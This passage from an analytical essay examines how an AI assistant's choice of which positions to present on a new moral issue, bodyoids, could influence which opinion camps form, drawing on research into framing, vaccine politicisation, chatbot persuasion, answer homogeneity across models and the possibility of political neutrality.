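| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |

The two groups differed by 0.08 among people who read only the definition, a gap that could easily be chance. They differed by 0.24 in the opposite direction among people who also read the balanced paragraphs. The paragraphs had no apparent effect on the overall average.

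This result counts against the idea that people will come to support nanotechnology as they hear more about it, which the published version, *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009), calls the familiarity hypothesis. It also means that a balanced description can still divide its readers. The paragraphs mentioned no party or campaign, so the division seems to have come from people's own outlooks. In a summary of this research, Kahan (2009) attributes people's first opinions to a rapid emotional reaction, since about 90% had an opinion even though most had heard little about nanotechnology.

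Each group moved only 0.16 points on a four-point scale, though, and the researchers used one-tailed tests, which make it easier for a difference in the predicted direction to count as significant. Nobody seems to have replicated the experiment. More importantly, nanotechnology has not become a major partisan issue in the United States in the two decades since. The people who moved apart in the survey did not know they had, and they had no reason to identify with others who had moved the same way.

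Facts may not do much to correct a first impression. In experiments on carbon nanotubes and genetically modified food, Druckman and Bolsen (2011, *Framing, Motivated Reasoning, and Opinions About Emergent Technologies*) found that adding facts to an argument made it little more persuasive, and that people who already had a clear opinion interpreted new facts in a way that supported it. The first description given to a reader who has just learned what a bodyoid is could therefore influence how they understand later ones, but only if it produces a clear opinion, which one paragraph may not do.

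A description that names enemies may divide people more directly. The Cultural Cognition Project, a research team that includes Kahan, showed some people an opinion piece that blamed an "anti-science virus" for disbelief in evolution, doubts about climate change, and the belief that vaccines cause autism. The team reports that these readers showed signs of dividing over childhood vaccines along the same lines as people divide over climate change and marijuana, although it considers growing public resistance to those vaccines a myth.

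This is closer to the start of the story about the 35 than the experiment with ten worlds is, because here the researchers changed the text. But the text was openly partisan and contemptuous of some readers, and few assistants would write anything like it. An assistant could make a milder version of the same mistake by saying that people who oppose bodyoids tend to oppose abortion. That might be roughly true at first, but supporters of abortion rights would learn from it which side to avoid.

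### Two vaccines that went different ways

A comparison of two vaccines suggests that the people who introduce an issue can affect who takes sides on it. Hepatitis B and human papillomavirus (HPV) are both sexually transmitted viruses that can cause cancer. Kahan and Landrum (2017), in *A Tale of Two Vaccines*, report that American states added the hepatitis B vaccine to their school requirements without controversy, and that more than 90% of 13- and 14-year-olds later had it. After regulators approved the first HPV vaccine in 2006, dozens of states considered requiring it, but all but one rejected the idea over the next few years.

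Kahan and Landrum put most of the blame on decisions by Merck, which made the HPV vaccine. The company asked for fast-track approval, which regulators could give only for women and girls, because only they were at risk of cervical cancer. The public therefore heard about a vaccine for 11- and 12-year-old girls against a sexually transmitted disease, and newspapers and magazines ran headlines about promiscuity.

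Merck also campaigned for state laws instead of waiting for public-health boards, which normally update the list with little publicity. It paid for lobbying by Women in Government, a group known for supporting sex education and opposing restrictions on abortion. It agreed to make large campaign contributions to Rick Perry, the Republican governor of Texas, who then ordered the vaccine for schoolgirls. The Texas legislature overturned his order. Merck ended its campaign once reporters uncovered the money.

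News coverage presented the vaccine as a dispute between the same groups that fought over gun control and climate change. Kahan and Landrum argue that without the campaign, most parents would have heard about the vaccine from a pediatrician they had chosen and trusted. Instead, many people learned which groups supported and opposed the vaccine before they learned much about it.

The chapter describes an experiment by Kahan and others that supports part of this account. Participants read arguments about the HPV vaccine from invented experts whose values seemed closer to or further from their own. They disagreed most when an expert with similar values made the argument they already leaned towards and an expert with different values opposed it. When the experts switched sides, the division disappeared. Kahan adds in *A Risky Science Communication Environment for Vaccines* that news reports of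 group conflict drove people further apart.

A rival explanation is that the HPV vaccine was bound to cause controversy because it involved girls, sex and parents' rights. The Cultural Cognition Project calls this answer "not wrong" but incomplete, because hepatitis B is sexually transmitted too. The comparison is only partly convincing, because hepatitis B also spreads through blood and from mother to baby, and American health authorities recommended the vaccine for all infants in 1991. A parent whose newborn is being vaccinated has less reason to think about sex than the parent of an 11-year-old girl.

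Some people may also have objected simply to Merck lobbying for a law that required its own product, whatever they thought of Women in Government. American politics was also more divided in 2006 than in the early 1990s, so almost any new requirement might have met more resistance. With only two vaccines to compare, nobody can separate these explanations. The experiment with invented experts shows that the identity of supporters can matter, but not how much it mattered in Texas.

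The hepatitis B vaccine has since become more controversial. In December 2025, the committee that advises the US government on vaccines voted to end the recommendation that every newborn receive it, over objections from many doctors. The virus still spreads as it did in the 1990s, which supports the view that an issue's content doesn't determine whether people fight over it. The vote also shows that a vaccine introduced with little controversy can become contested later.

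### When descriptions have little effect

Researchers use the term *framing* for describing an issue in a way that emphasises one consideration over others. In *A Theory of Framing and Opinion Formation in Competitive Elite Environments*, Chong and Druckman (2007) give the example of a Ku Klux Klan rally, which politicians can present as a matter of free speech or of public safety. People who see only one of these frames often move towards it. In *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing*, Sniderman and Theriault (2004) showed some people both opposing frames at once, and they mostly took the position that fitted their existing values.

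This is good news for an assistant that presents several positions, but later experiments qualify it. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, also from 2007, Chong and Druckman found that the quality of a frame mattered more than how often people encountered it. Opposing frames of similar strength tended to cancel out, while a strong frame beat a weak one. Each side of an old issue has had years to find its best arguments. With a new issue such as bodyoids, the assistant may have a polished case from the proposers and have to come up with the opposing case itself, so the two frames may not be equally strong.

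Competing frames also cancel out only on the question they address. An answer could give equally strong arguments for and against protecting bodyoids and leave readers' opinions on protection unchanged. But it would still present protection as what people disagree about, and it would still leave out the 35's objection to the market.

Framing effects often fade as well. Druckman and Nelson (2003), in *Framing and Deliberation*, found that articles about campaign finance had only short-lived effects on readers' opinions. Conversation removed these effects when people had read different articles, but not when they had read the same one. If most people ask similar assistants about bodyoids and get similar answers, they may have fewer conversations that correct a slanted first impression.

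An effect that fades within days could still help create a camp if someone acts on it before it fades. In the experiment with ten worlds, later participants responded to what earlier ones had said, whether or not the earlier ones still believed it. A columnist might read an assistant's answer on Monday, publish an article on Tuesday, and change her mind by Friday, after thousands of people have read the article. This is a guess about how the findings fit together, since no experiment seems to have followed an effect from a description to an early supporter and then to other people.

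Signals about parties also have limited influence. Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus (2013) found that people relied more on party endorsements, and less on the strength of the arguments, when they read that the parties were far apart. *The Influence of Partisan Motivated Reasoning on Public Opinion*, by Bolsen, Druckman and Cook, reports an experiment on an energy law. Party loyalty had less influence when people had a reason to form an accurate opinion, or when they learned that some politicians from each party supported the law.

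Warnings can help too. Bolsen and Druckman (2015), in *Counteracting the Politicization of Science*, found that warning people in advance that others might politicise a scientific issue weakened the effect of politicisation. Corrections afterwards also worked, but less well. An assistant answering an early question about bodyoids could therefore add one accurate sentence saying that the issue has no established sides yet and that a reader's usual allies may disagree about it. The experiments did not test that wording.

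Existing values also limit which camps can form. Macy and colleagues accept that religious and ideological commitments affect opinions on issues such as reproductive rights. A reader who agrees with Catholic World Report that every living human body is a person is unlikely to support bodyoid companies just because a few people they admire do. The people early supporters can influence are mostly those who could go either way.

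### From agreeing to belonging together

People can share an opinion without forming a camp, and none of these experiments created a new camp. Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union shows that camps can form around a position fairly quickly. Hobolt, Leeper and Tilley (2021), in *Divided by the Vote*, found that many people had come to think of themselves as Leavers or Remainers. Both groups included supporters of different political parties, and Leavers and Remainers were as prejudiced against each other as supporters of rival parties were.

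Like some assistants' answers, the ballot paper listed two positions and left out others, such as leaving the Union but staying in its single market. But voters had to choose one of the two, and their votes were counted. The vote also came after months of campaigning and was followed by years of argument about the result. A reader can close an assistant's answer without choosing anything, so an answer on its own is likely to do much less to divide people into camps.

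Experiments also show little about how opposition forms. When Republicans in the ten-worlds experiment rejected a statement that Democrats liked, they might have been avoiding the Democrats or following other Republicans, and the design can't separate the two. *How out-group animosity can shape partisan divisions* (2025) models how hostility to the other party might contribute. It builds on the finding that people's tendency to associate with similar people can amplify correlations that began by chance.

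Another 2025 model, *How opinion variation among in-groups can skew perceptions of ideological polarization*, suggests that people see society as more divided when members of their own group become more alike. The researchers applied it to German opinions on climate change. If it is right, the 35 might start to see the people who favour companies as more extreme simply because the 35 had begun to agree more closely with one another. Both papers derive their results from assumptions about people, and neither tests how opposition forms on a new issue.

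The middle step, in which people choose a side on an unfamiliar issue by looking at who is already there, has the most direct experimental support. There is weaker evidence that a description can divide readers by outlook before they know who supports each position. The idea that an assistant's list of positions determines who speaks up first is an inference, and so is the idea that the 35 would come to identify with one another after reading about themselves. To test these ideas, researchers would have to give different lists to separate groups, let people see who had chosen each position, and check after enough time had passed whether people still cared about the position they chose.

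## How far an AI assistant's description can influence which camps form

If many people ask the same AI assistant to explain bodyoids, they might all come away with the same idea of what the argument is about. If 100 columnists explained bodyoids instead, some would probably ask whether the body deserves protection and others whether companies should be allowed to sell it. Their readers would then have different ideas of the argument and might correct each other.

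*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, including about politics. Probably very few of those conversations are about moral questions as new as the ones bodyoids raise, but on such a question the assistant's description may have few competitors.

### Why shared slants do not average out

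Suppose a description scores +1 if it is organised around protection and −1 if it is organised around profit, with each equally likely. The average score of many descriptions is 0 if half are organised around each, and +1 or −1 if all are organised around the same one.

*Variance* measures how far a number tends to fall from its expected value. If each of n descriptions has variance s², and r is the correlation between any two of them, the variance of their average is:

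s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

In this example, s² is 1. If 100 writers choose independently, r is 0 and the variance of the average is 0.01. About 96% of the time, between 40 and 60 of the writers will choose protection.

Now suppose there is an 80% chance that all 100 writers follow the same coin toss and a 20% chance that each tosses their own coin. Then r is 0.8 and the variance is 0.802. Most of the time, every reader hears the same question. Even a million writers would hardly reduce the variance, because only the second part of the formula shrinks as n grows.

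The formula gives every description the same weight, although a popular assistant reaches far more people than an obscure one. It also doesn't measure a preference that all the writers share from the start. If each one independently chose protection nine times in ten, the variance would be tiny, but the descriptions would still be lopsided. The formula also leaves out whether readers believe, remember or argue with a description.

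The 0.8 is also invented. Human writers' descriptions are correlated too, since many newspapers print the same agency story. An assistant therefore makes things worse only if its answers are more alike than the descriptions people would otherwise have read.

### Opinions on unfamiliar issues

A shared slant matters only if it affects readers. The most relevant experiment, reported by Fisher, Feng and colleagues in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), asked 299 American Democrats and Republicans about obscure political topics, including the Lacey Act of 1900, which restricts trade in wildlife, and covenant marriage, which is harder to end than ordinary marriage. Participants gave their opinions, sent a chatbot between three and twenty messages about each topic, and gave their opinions again. Without telling participants, the researchers had instructed the chatbot,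 GPT-3.5, to be liberal, conservative or neutral.

People often moved towards the chatbot's side, even when it was opposed to their own party's. On topics that liberals usually support, the odds of a larger shift in the conservative direction were about four times as high with the conservative chatbot as with the neutral one, for members of both parties. The results were similar among people who knew nothing about the topic beforehand, and noticing the bias did not reduce its effect.

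The neutral chatbot also moved people in both parties in a liberal direction on the topics liberals usually support. Fisher and colleagues suggest that opinions on obscure issues may depend on which aspect seems most important, because no politician has told people where their party stands. The same would apply to bodyoids. But the experiment had no group that learned about the topics without a chatbot, so plain facts might have moved people just as far.

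What participants typed may matter as much as how far their views moved. In 80.7% of cases, the first message asked what the topic was, and only about 6% of people asked for the chatbot's opinion. When someone asks "What is a bodyoid?", the choice of what to emphasize is left almost entirely to the assistant.

The study measured opinions only immediately after the conversation, and it used GPT-3.5, which is now an old model. The topics were also new only to the participants. Covenant marriage already had supporters and critics, so the chatbot did not have to work out what the sides were.

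### Influence without an attempt to persuade

Two of the three chatbots in that experiment were told to be partisan, whereas an assistant describing bodyoids would normally be told to be fair. Stray and colleagues cite *Hidden Persuaders*, a 2024 paper by Potter and others, as evidence that talking to a model can change political attitudes even when nobody intends it to.

Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, tested a similar idea with accurate summaries of history. They had 1,912 Americans read about the Seattle general strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led to departments of ethnic studies. Some read Wikipedia's account, and others read a GPT-4o summary, either the default version or one with a deliberate political slant. They then answered questions on related issues, such as when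 strikes are appropriate. In the table, 1 is extremely conservative and 5 is extremely liberal.

| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 |
| GPT-4o, liberal slant | 3.67 | +0.21 |
| GPT-4o, conservative slant | 3.36 | −0.11 |

Compared with Wikipedia's account, the default summary shifted readers' opinions about as much as the deliberately conservative one did. The shift was small, equal to one reader in ten moving a single step on the scale and the other nine not moving. Wikipedia's account has its own emphasis, so the study can't establish which text was closer to neutral. It shows that two accurate descriptions of the same events can leave readers with slightly different opinions.

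Writing assistants seem to have larger effects, at least when researchers make them one-sided. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. An assistant that favoured one answer changed both what people wrote and their answers in a survey afterwards.

Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes two newer experiments in which more than 2,500 people wrote about questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal. Biased suggestions from an AI shifted their opinions by almost half a point on a five-point scale. Even people who accepted none of the suggestions changed their views somewhat. About three quarters of those who got AI help called the suggestions reasonable and balanced. The participants only wanted help with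 an essay, but the researchers chose which side the AI favored, so the experiments don't show what an ordinary assistant would do.

An AI can also take part in a political argument without changing anyone's position. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one person in a divisive online conversation an assistant that suggested messages. The other person thought the conversation was better, and both became more willing to let opponents speak, but their views on policy stayed the same. That assistant was meant to improve the conversation, whereas an assistant asked about a new issue also has to supply the content. *Reactive Writers* (2026) points out that even an assistant that avoids politics must choose which framings, examples or arguments to present.

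### Deliberate persuasion and how long it lasts

Experiments in which a chatbot tries to persuade people give a rough upper limit on the influence of an ordinary description. Lin and colleagues published one in *Nature* in December 2025. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that in 2024 more than 2,300 Americans rated their support for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris out of 100, then talked for about six minutes to a chatbot that favoured one of them. Harris voters who talked to a pro-Trump chatbot moved almost four points towards him. Chatbots that agreed with a voter had little effect.

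*AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on this study and another, estimates that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. That figure is only loosely comparable to a change in support, because someone can move four points on a scale of support and still vote the same way. Nature Asia (2025) adds that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear whether the effect would be the same in a real campaign.

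Hackenburg and colleagues found larger effects in conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. Their chatbots argued for positions on British policy and were more persuasive than even champion debaters. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points out of 100 to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, and that remaining effect could easily be chance. Most, but not quite all, of a single conversation's effect on opinion therefore seems to disappear within a year.

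The chatbots' advantage seems to come from how many factual claims they made, which averaged about 37 per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human speed and length, they made about 12 and did no better than debaters with extra coaching. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. An assistant could therefore favour a position by offering ten facts for it and two for its rival, even if each position got a paragraph. Most of the early facts about bodyoids came from the people who proposed them.

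An assistant might influence which camps form even if it gave everyone the same paragraph about bodyoids. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that messages tailored to the reader, and messages that drew the reader into a conversation, were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. An assistant that adapted its answer to each person might therefore have about the same influence as one that didn't.

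In all these experiments, the researchers chose the question and measured how people's views on it changed, so the results can't show whether a different question would have changed whom people saw as their allies.

### How alike different models' answers are

People use different assistants, so r also depends on whether those assistants give similar answers. To measure similarity, researchers usually have a program turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then score how closely two lists match, with 1 for a perfect match. The best-known study of this, *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang and others, 2025), found average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82 between different models on 100 open-ended prompts.

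Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) showed in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that answers to the same prompt score about 0.7 for similarity even when they express different ideas, because they are about the same thing. The original study had compared its scores with those for answers to unrelated prompts, which are close to 0.1. Some similarity remained after this correction, as answers in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as answers with different ideas did.

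Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. They rejected the original claim that such answers form two clusters, because about 80% of the answers compared time to a river and the rest used many rare metaphors. If answers about bodyoids followed the same pattern, most might be about whether the body is a person, and a few about money.

Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) made a comparison with human answers, which the critique had called for. In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, they gave 390 prompts in 13 languages to 23 publicly downloadable models and compared the results with answers by human volunteers.

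| Answers to the same prompt from | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Different people | 0.657 |
| Different models | 0.750 |
| The same model, asked repeatedly | 0.857 |

Answers from different models were more alike than answers from different people in every language except Basque. Switching models still gave more variety than asking the same one again. However, the prompts were general, and the study did not include the models behind ChatGPT or Claude. The models' answers were also about four times as long as the human ones. The researchers checked that length did not explain the similarity among one model's answers, but did not repeat that check across models.

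These scores can't be used to estimate r, because two answers about bodyoids could use much the same words even if one focused on protection and the other on profit. A better test would be to ask 50 models for "the different views" on bodyoids and record the main question each answer addressed. If that question was protection in 45 of the answers, it would be a bigger concern than a high similarity score.

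One response is to want assistants that differ from each other. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, call this "neutrality through diversity" and define it as the variance between models' answers exceeding some threshold. In the formula, the expected variance between models is s²(1 − r), which is 1 when they choose independently and only 0.2 when r is 0.8. This diversity helps the public as a whole more than it helps a person who asks only one assistant.

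### When model-written text becomes a source

An assistant's description can also reach people who never asked for it. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) reports that AI-assisted writing is already widespread in politics, law, academia and industry. Hackenburg and colleagues say that AI writes a growing share of social media posts, including in political forums. Shu and colleagues report that people increasingly learn about history from Google's AI Overview, a summary that appears with search results, and that Elon Musk's company xAI has used AI to produce an encyclopedia, Grokipedia.

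This matters most when few other pages discuss an issue, as with bodyoids in the spring of 2025. Suppose three students had asked an assistant about bodyoids then, and each had posted an essay dividing opinion into "defenders of human dignity" and "supporters of medical progress". An assistant that searched the web the next week might have found three sources for that division that looked separate but all came from one model's answer. OpenAI's October 2025 rule favours views that reliable sources support, so if a newspaper or a scholar then repeated the division, a model's guess could look well documented.

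The same essays could end up in the training data of later models, including those of other companies. Those models would then give more similar answers, which would raise r. No one knows how often this happens with a new moral issue. Human writers can stop the process by publishing something different, as Catholic World Report and Blaze Media did with bodyoids.

### Reasons to expect less influence

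People often bring their own wording to an assistant. Most participants in the experiment on obscure topics began with a plain question, but they had only just heard of the topic from the researchers. Someone who learns about bodyoids from an article that calls them "zombies" or "organ sacks" may ask whether the zombies feel pain, and the assistant then has to respond to the journalist's framing.

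Politicians and the media also reach people who never ask an assistant anything. The HPV vaccine dispute became partisan through lobbying and news coverage, without AI. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages differ far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are. A governor's speech about bodyoids could therefore matter more than a slightly slanted answer that a few thousand people read.

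Experiments also make people pay attention. Fisher, Feng and colleagues required at least three messages per task, and Hackenburg and colleagues concede that 14 minutes of conversation would be hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. Outside a study, someone who asks an assistant about bodyoids may read only two sentences of the answer.

Reputation could also limit an assistant's influence. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less persuasive in correcting people's misconceptions about economics when they thought it was politically biased. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that noticing a chatbot's bias did not protect people from it. One possible explanation is that suspicion works better when people have it before a conversation than when it develops during one.

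Finally, models' answers vary with the issue and the prompt. Most models' default answers lean liberal on average, but Stray and colleagues found a few issues on which most of them leaned conservative, so nobody could safely predict which way they would lean on bodyoids. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably produced more varied answers. But users have to know to ask for variety, and a different prompt doesn't always help. GPT-4o's liberal framing of history persisted when Shu and colleagues removed the instruction to act as a historian and teacher.

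These are good reasons to doubt that an assistant could create a camp among people who already have strong views or trusted leaders. They apply less to the first weeks of an issue, when few politicians or journalists have said anything and many people are asking what it is.

### An experiment on the choice of sides

None of these studies varied which sides an assistant presented on a new issue and then followed people's opinions. Such a study would need an issue as unfamiliar as bodyoids were in spring 2025 and groups of people who could talk to each other, because opinion cascades happen between people.

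Researchers could recruit 3,000 people and randomly divide them into 60 online groups of 50. In 20 groups, everyone would read an assistant's answer organised around protection. In another 20, everyone would read one organised around profit. In the last 20, half the members would read each answer. Both answers would contain the same facts and be the same length.

After the groups had discussed the issue, the researchers would ask each person to describe the disagreement in their own words. They would then ask for the person's opinions on protection and profit, and which other members they felt they agreed with. People with the views of the 35, who see nothing to protect but dislike the market, would be the most informative. If they felt closer to the 20 after reading about protection and closer to the 30 after reading about profit, the assistant's choice would have changed whom they saw as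 allies. The researchers would repeat the questions a day, a month and a year later.

The study would need this many people because members of a group influence each other. If the correlation between two members' answers were 0.05, then by the same formula a group of 50 would provide about as much information as 14 or 15 independent people, and all 3,000 would provide about as much as 870.

The mixed groups would show whether it matters that everyone hears the same description. If people in the mixed groups corrected each other and people in the other groups did not, a shared slant would be a greater danger than the small effects on individual readers suggest. If all three kinds of group looked alike after a year, the assistant's choice of sides would probably have had no lasting effect, even if it changed what people said on the first day.

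## Whether any way of choosing the positions is neutral

An experiment might show that readers see different people as allies when an answer about bodyoids groups people by their views on protection than when it groups them by their views on profit. But it would not show which answer was slanted, because that would require an unslanted answer for comparison, and there may not be one.

The case against neutrality uses the idea of a *reference set*, the list of positions against which someone judges an answer's balance or coverage:

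1. An answer that presents several sides needs a reference set.
2. On an emerging issue, nothing outside the answer supplies one.
3. Every possible reference set helps some positions more than another set would.
4. No reference set has a better claim than the others to be the standard.
5. Therefore, no answer is neutral.

### Where the premises are weak

An answer that presents several sides almost certainly needs a reference set, since anyone who complains that it leaves out a view must have a longer list in mind. But many answers don't present sides. If a user asks whether anyone can make a bodyoid today, the assistant can say no. If a user asks for "the different views", it could give only reasons, such as the shortage of organs, without saying who holds which position. It would still have to choose which reasons to give, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI points out that nobody can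 present the facts without some standard for which facts matter most.

When an issue is established, many of the perspectives an answer should cover are already known. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts on 100 topics, which the company took from American party platforms and from issues prominent in the culture. Among other faults, the test measures lopsided coverage of perspectives. Anyone adding bodyoids to the test would first have to decide which perspectives an answer should cover. A new issue occasionally comes with a list of positions, as when a committee must approve, reject or postpone an application, but a general question about bodyoids does not.

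The third premise is true of almost any two lists that differ in more than wording, but it only compares lists. Adding commercial sale to a list may make transplants look more moderate than they would on a shorter list, but this favours transplants only if the shorter list was the proper standard. The argument therefore depends heavily on the fourth premise.

That premise is too strong. A list of positions on bodyoids that includes only a ban and unrestricted sale is a worse guide than one that also includes research. The Center for Human-Compatible AI counts a position as significant if many people hold it, or perhaps if it has consequences for many people. Before anyone has a view, there are no supporters to count, but some consequences are foreseeable. Transplants would affect patients who need organs, so a list that ignored transplants would be poor. Tests like this rule out the bad lists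 but leave several decent ones, and the assistant still has to choose among them.

### Unavoidable defaults

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describe a similar problem in *Nudge* (2008). A school cafeteria has to put its food in some order, and the order affects what pupils take. If their choices depend on the order, the manager can't avoid influencing them by copying what they would choose on their own, because there is no such choice to copy. Thaler and Sunstein conclude that some influence is unavoidable, and that the manager should arrange the food to make the pupils better off while leaving them free to take something else.

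Their remedy doesn't suit moral positions. The manager can cite evidence that fruit is healthier than cake, but an assistant that arranged positions so that readers ended up with the best one would have taken a side. The problem itself still applies to moral positions. Suppose 100 people are about to read an answer on bodyoids, and 60 of them have no view. There are several ways to define a neutral effect on them.

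| | Ban | Research only | Transplants | No view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reading, or if the answer has no effect | 20 | 10 | 10 | 60 |
| After reading, if each position gains equally | 40 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| After reading, if each gains in proportion to its support | 50 | 25 | 25 | 0 |

The Center for Human-Compatible AI gives a good reason not to require that a model have no effect on people's opinions. A model trained never to change anyone's mind would have to keep good arguments from people, or even lie to them. In an experiment from early 2024, conversations with several models made people up to two percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden. The center argues that this shift is not in itself evidence of bias, because it matters whether people heard better arguments or misleading ones.

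Whether equal gains seem fair depends on how the positions are listed. If the assistant merges research and transplants into "allow bodyoids", the two remaining positions each gain 30 supporters, and the ban ends with 50 instead of 40. Nobody can tell whether the gains are equal without first settling the reference set, but the measure was meant to help settle it.

This problem doesn't arise if each position gains in proportion to the support it already has, since the ban gets 50 whether or not the assistant merges the other positions. But this standard favors whichever position people heard about first, and on a very new issue, early support may depend on little more than which article people read.

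Another possible standard is what readers would think after long reflection, but the assistant would have to guess what that is. Mowshowitz quotes a passage from OpenAI's October 2026 rules that warns the model not to treat its prediction of what a user might eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. The passage is about individual users, but predicting the considered view of a whole public seems even harder.

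So "neutral in effect" has no single meaning here. This is awkward for the critic as well as for the assistant, because someone who complains that an answer favoured transplants has to say what they are comparing it with.

### Aim, effect and procedure

An assistant has *neutrality of aim* if it does not intend to favour a position, *neutrality of effect* if it does not in fact favour one, and *neutrality of procedure* if it chooses positions by a rule that does not depend on which one gains. The five-step argument is not about intentions, and it is strongest against neutrality of effect.

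In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher and colleagues define neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others. They argue that nobody can achieve it, partly because the ideal itself rests on values such as tolerance and civility. That is true, and those values count against someone who thinks their opponents should not get a hearing, but they give no advantage to the 30, the 35 or any of the other invented groups. Fisher and colleagues also argue that the middle of the political spectrum is a position like any other. This is a much bigger problem for an assistant that recommends the middle than for one that describes it alongside other positions.

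Fisher and colleagues add that nobody can fully know a decision-maker's intentions, and that a decision's consequences are hard to predict. This means nobody can be certain an answer is neutral. An answer could still be neutral, though, just as a judge can be impartial even if nobody can fully know her intentions.

They allow for one possible exception, which they call neutrality of justification. A rule is neutral in this sense if the reasons for it don't depend on one idea of the good life being better than another. They think this may be possible for people who accept some underlying values, such as tolerance. A rule for listing positions on bodyoids could plausibly meet this standard. The rule "List what would change the treatment of patients or animals" doesn't depend on any view of what a bodyoid is, though it depends on the view that patients and animals matter.

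Neutrality of aim also seems achievable. People disagree about whether a model has intentions, but those who write its instructions certainly have them. OpenAI's October 2025 rules forbid the model to steer users "in pursuit of an agenda of its own", and mention omitting viewpoints as one way to steer. An assistant that omits the option of delaying all bodyoid research by oversight is not pursuing such an agenda, but its readers still miss a position.

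Researchers could test for a hidden bias by reversing the roles in the story, so that a church proposes bodyoids and biotechnology companies object, and checking whether the model still presents the same question as the main one. If it switched to whichever question made the companies look better, that would show that its choice depended on who benefited.

### Neutrality as a matter of degree

Fisher and colleagues take from the philosopher Joseph Raz (1986) the idea that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". An answer that falls short of complete neutrality can still be closer to it than another answer, so they do not conclude that companies should give up on neutrality.

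Judging which is closer requires a measure, and different measures can give different results, as the 100 invented people with views on protection and profit can show. For each answer below, the gap is the difference between the two sides in the share of people whose view is included.

| The answer gives the views of | Gap when grouped by protection | Gap when grouped by profit |
|---|---|---|
| The 30 and the 35 | 3 points | 100 points |
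| The 15 and the 35 | 30 points | 11 points |
| All four groups | 0 points | 0 points |

The answer with all four groups does better than the other two on both measures, so it is reasonable to call it more neutral. The other two can't be ranked this way, because each does better on one measure. Someone could rank them by deciding that protection matters more than profit, but that is one of the things people disagree about.

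Raz's idea therefore still allows some answers to be compared for neutrality. It does not make the answer with all four groups completely neutral, because a third question might reveal a view it leaves out. For example, if ten people wanted a delay until scientists could show that the bodies feel nothing, none of the four descriptions would mention their view.

### Eight ways to approximate neutrality

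Fisher and colleagues propose eight techniques. Four apply to a single answer, three to a whole AI system, and the last to all the systems people use. Only two clearly fail when there are no sides, though each of the others has a drawback or works only under certain conditions.

| Technique | What it involves | On an issue without sides |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Declining to answer | Possible, but the user has to rely on other sources |
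| Avoidance | Giving related information instead of an answer | Possible, but most early facts come from the proposers |
| Reasonable pluralism | Presenting all reasonable viewpoints | Fails until someone makes the list |
| Output transparency | Labelling an answer as biased | Works if the label explains what the assistant chose |
| Uniform neutrality | Treating all users alike | Works, but everyone gets the same slant |
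| Reflective neutrality | Matching the user's own bias | Fails for users with no view |
| System transparency | Documenting a system's biases | Works for the rule, less well for its results |
| Neutrality through diversity | Relying on many systems with different biases | Works if the systems differ on this issue |

An assistant that avoids a moral question by giving only facts can still seem to favor a position. Fisher and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how much of a budget should go to schools. An assistant that replies with the current figure, 30%, may seem to endorse it. Similarly, an assistant that tells users only that nobody can make a bodyoid yet might suggest that rules aren't urgent.

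Output transparency looks like the most useful of the eight. An assistant could say that it has sorted people by whether they think the body deserves protection, and that sorting them by their view of companies would group them differently. The assistant only has to describe honestly what it did, so it doesn't need a list of camps. But Fisher and colleagues warn that labelling a bias does not remove its influence, and a reader may skip the label.

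One proposal for whole systems is a "political nutrition label" that would break bias down by type, such as economic and social. A reader would learn little from either type about how the system handles bodyoids, but a label could still describe how the system looks for positions when it finds only one or two sources.

The Center for Human-Compatible AI doubts that a variety of systems is enough. No designer can work out the right stance on every present and future issue, so each system still needs a sensible default for those its designers never considered, such as bodyoids.

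In tests by Fisher and colleagues, 99.3% of GPT-4o's answers to political opinion questions counted as reasonable pluralism. That model is now old, and the result is weak evidence about new issues because the questions came from sources such as the Political Compass quiz, whose topics have well-known sides. GPT-4o also labelled the answers, and a human check of a small sample found 75% agreement. If an answer about bodyoids left out the 35, a grader that would also have left them out would probably miss the omission.

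### Refusing to answer, or waiting

An assistant that avoids all these choices by saying nothing may still favour one side. OpenAI says in its October 2025 rules that refusing to discuss a polarizing topic is "itself a form of agenda", because it implicitly endorses the status quo narrative. Its example is a question about Tiananmen Square, where a model that declines to answer helps a government that censors the subject. Fisher and colleagues argue more generally that inaction favours the stronger side.

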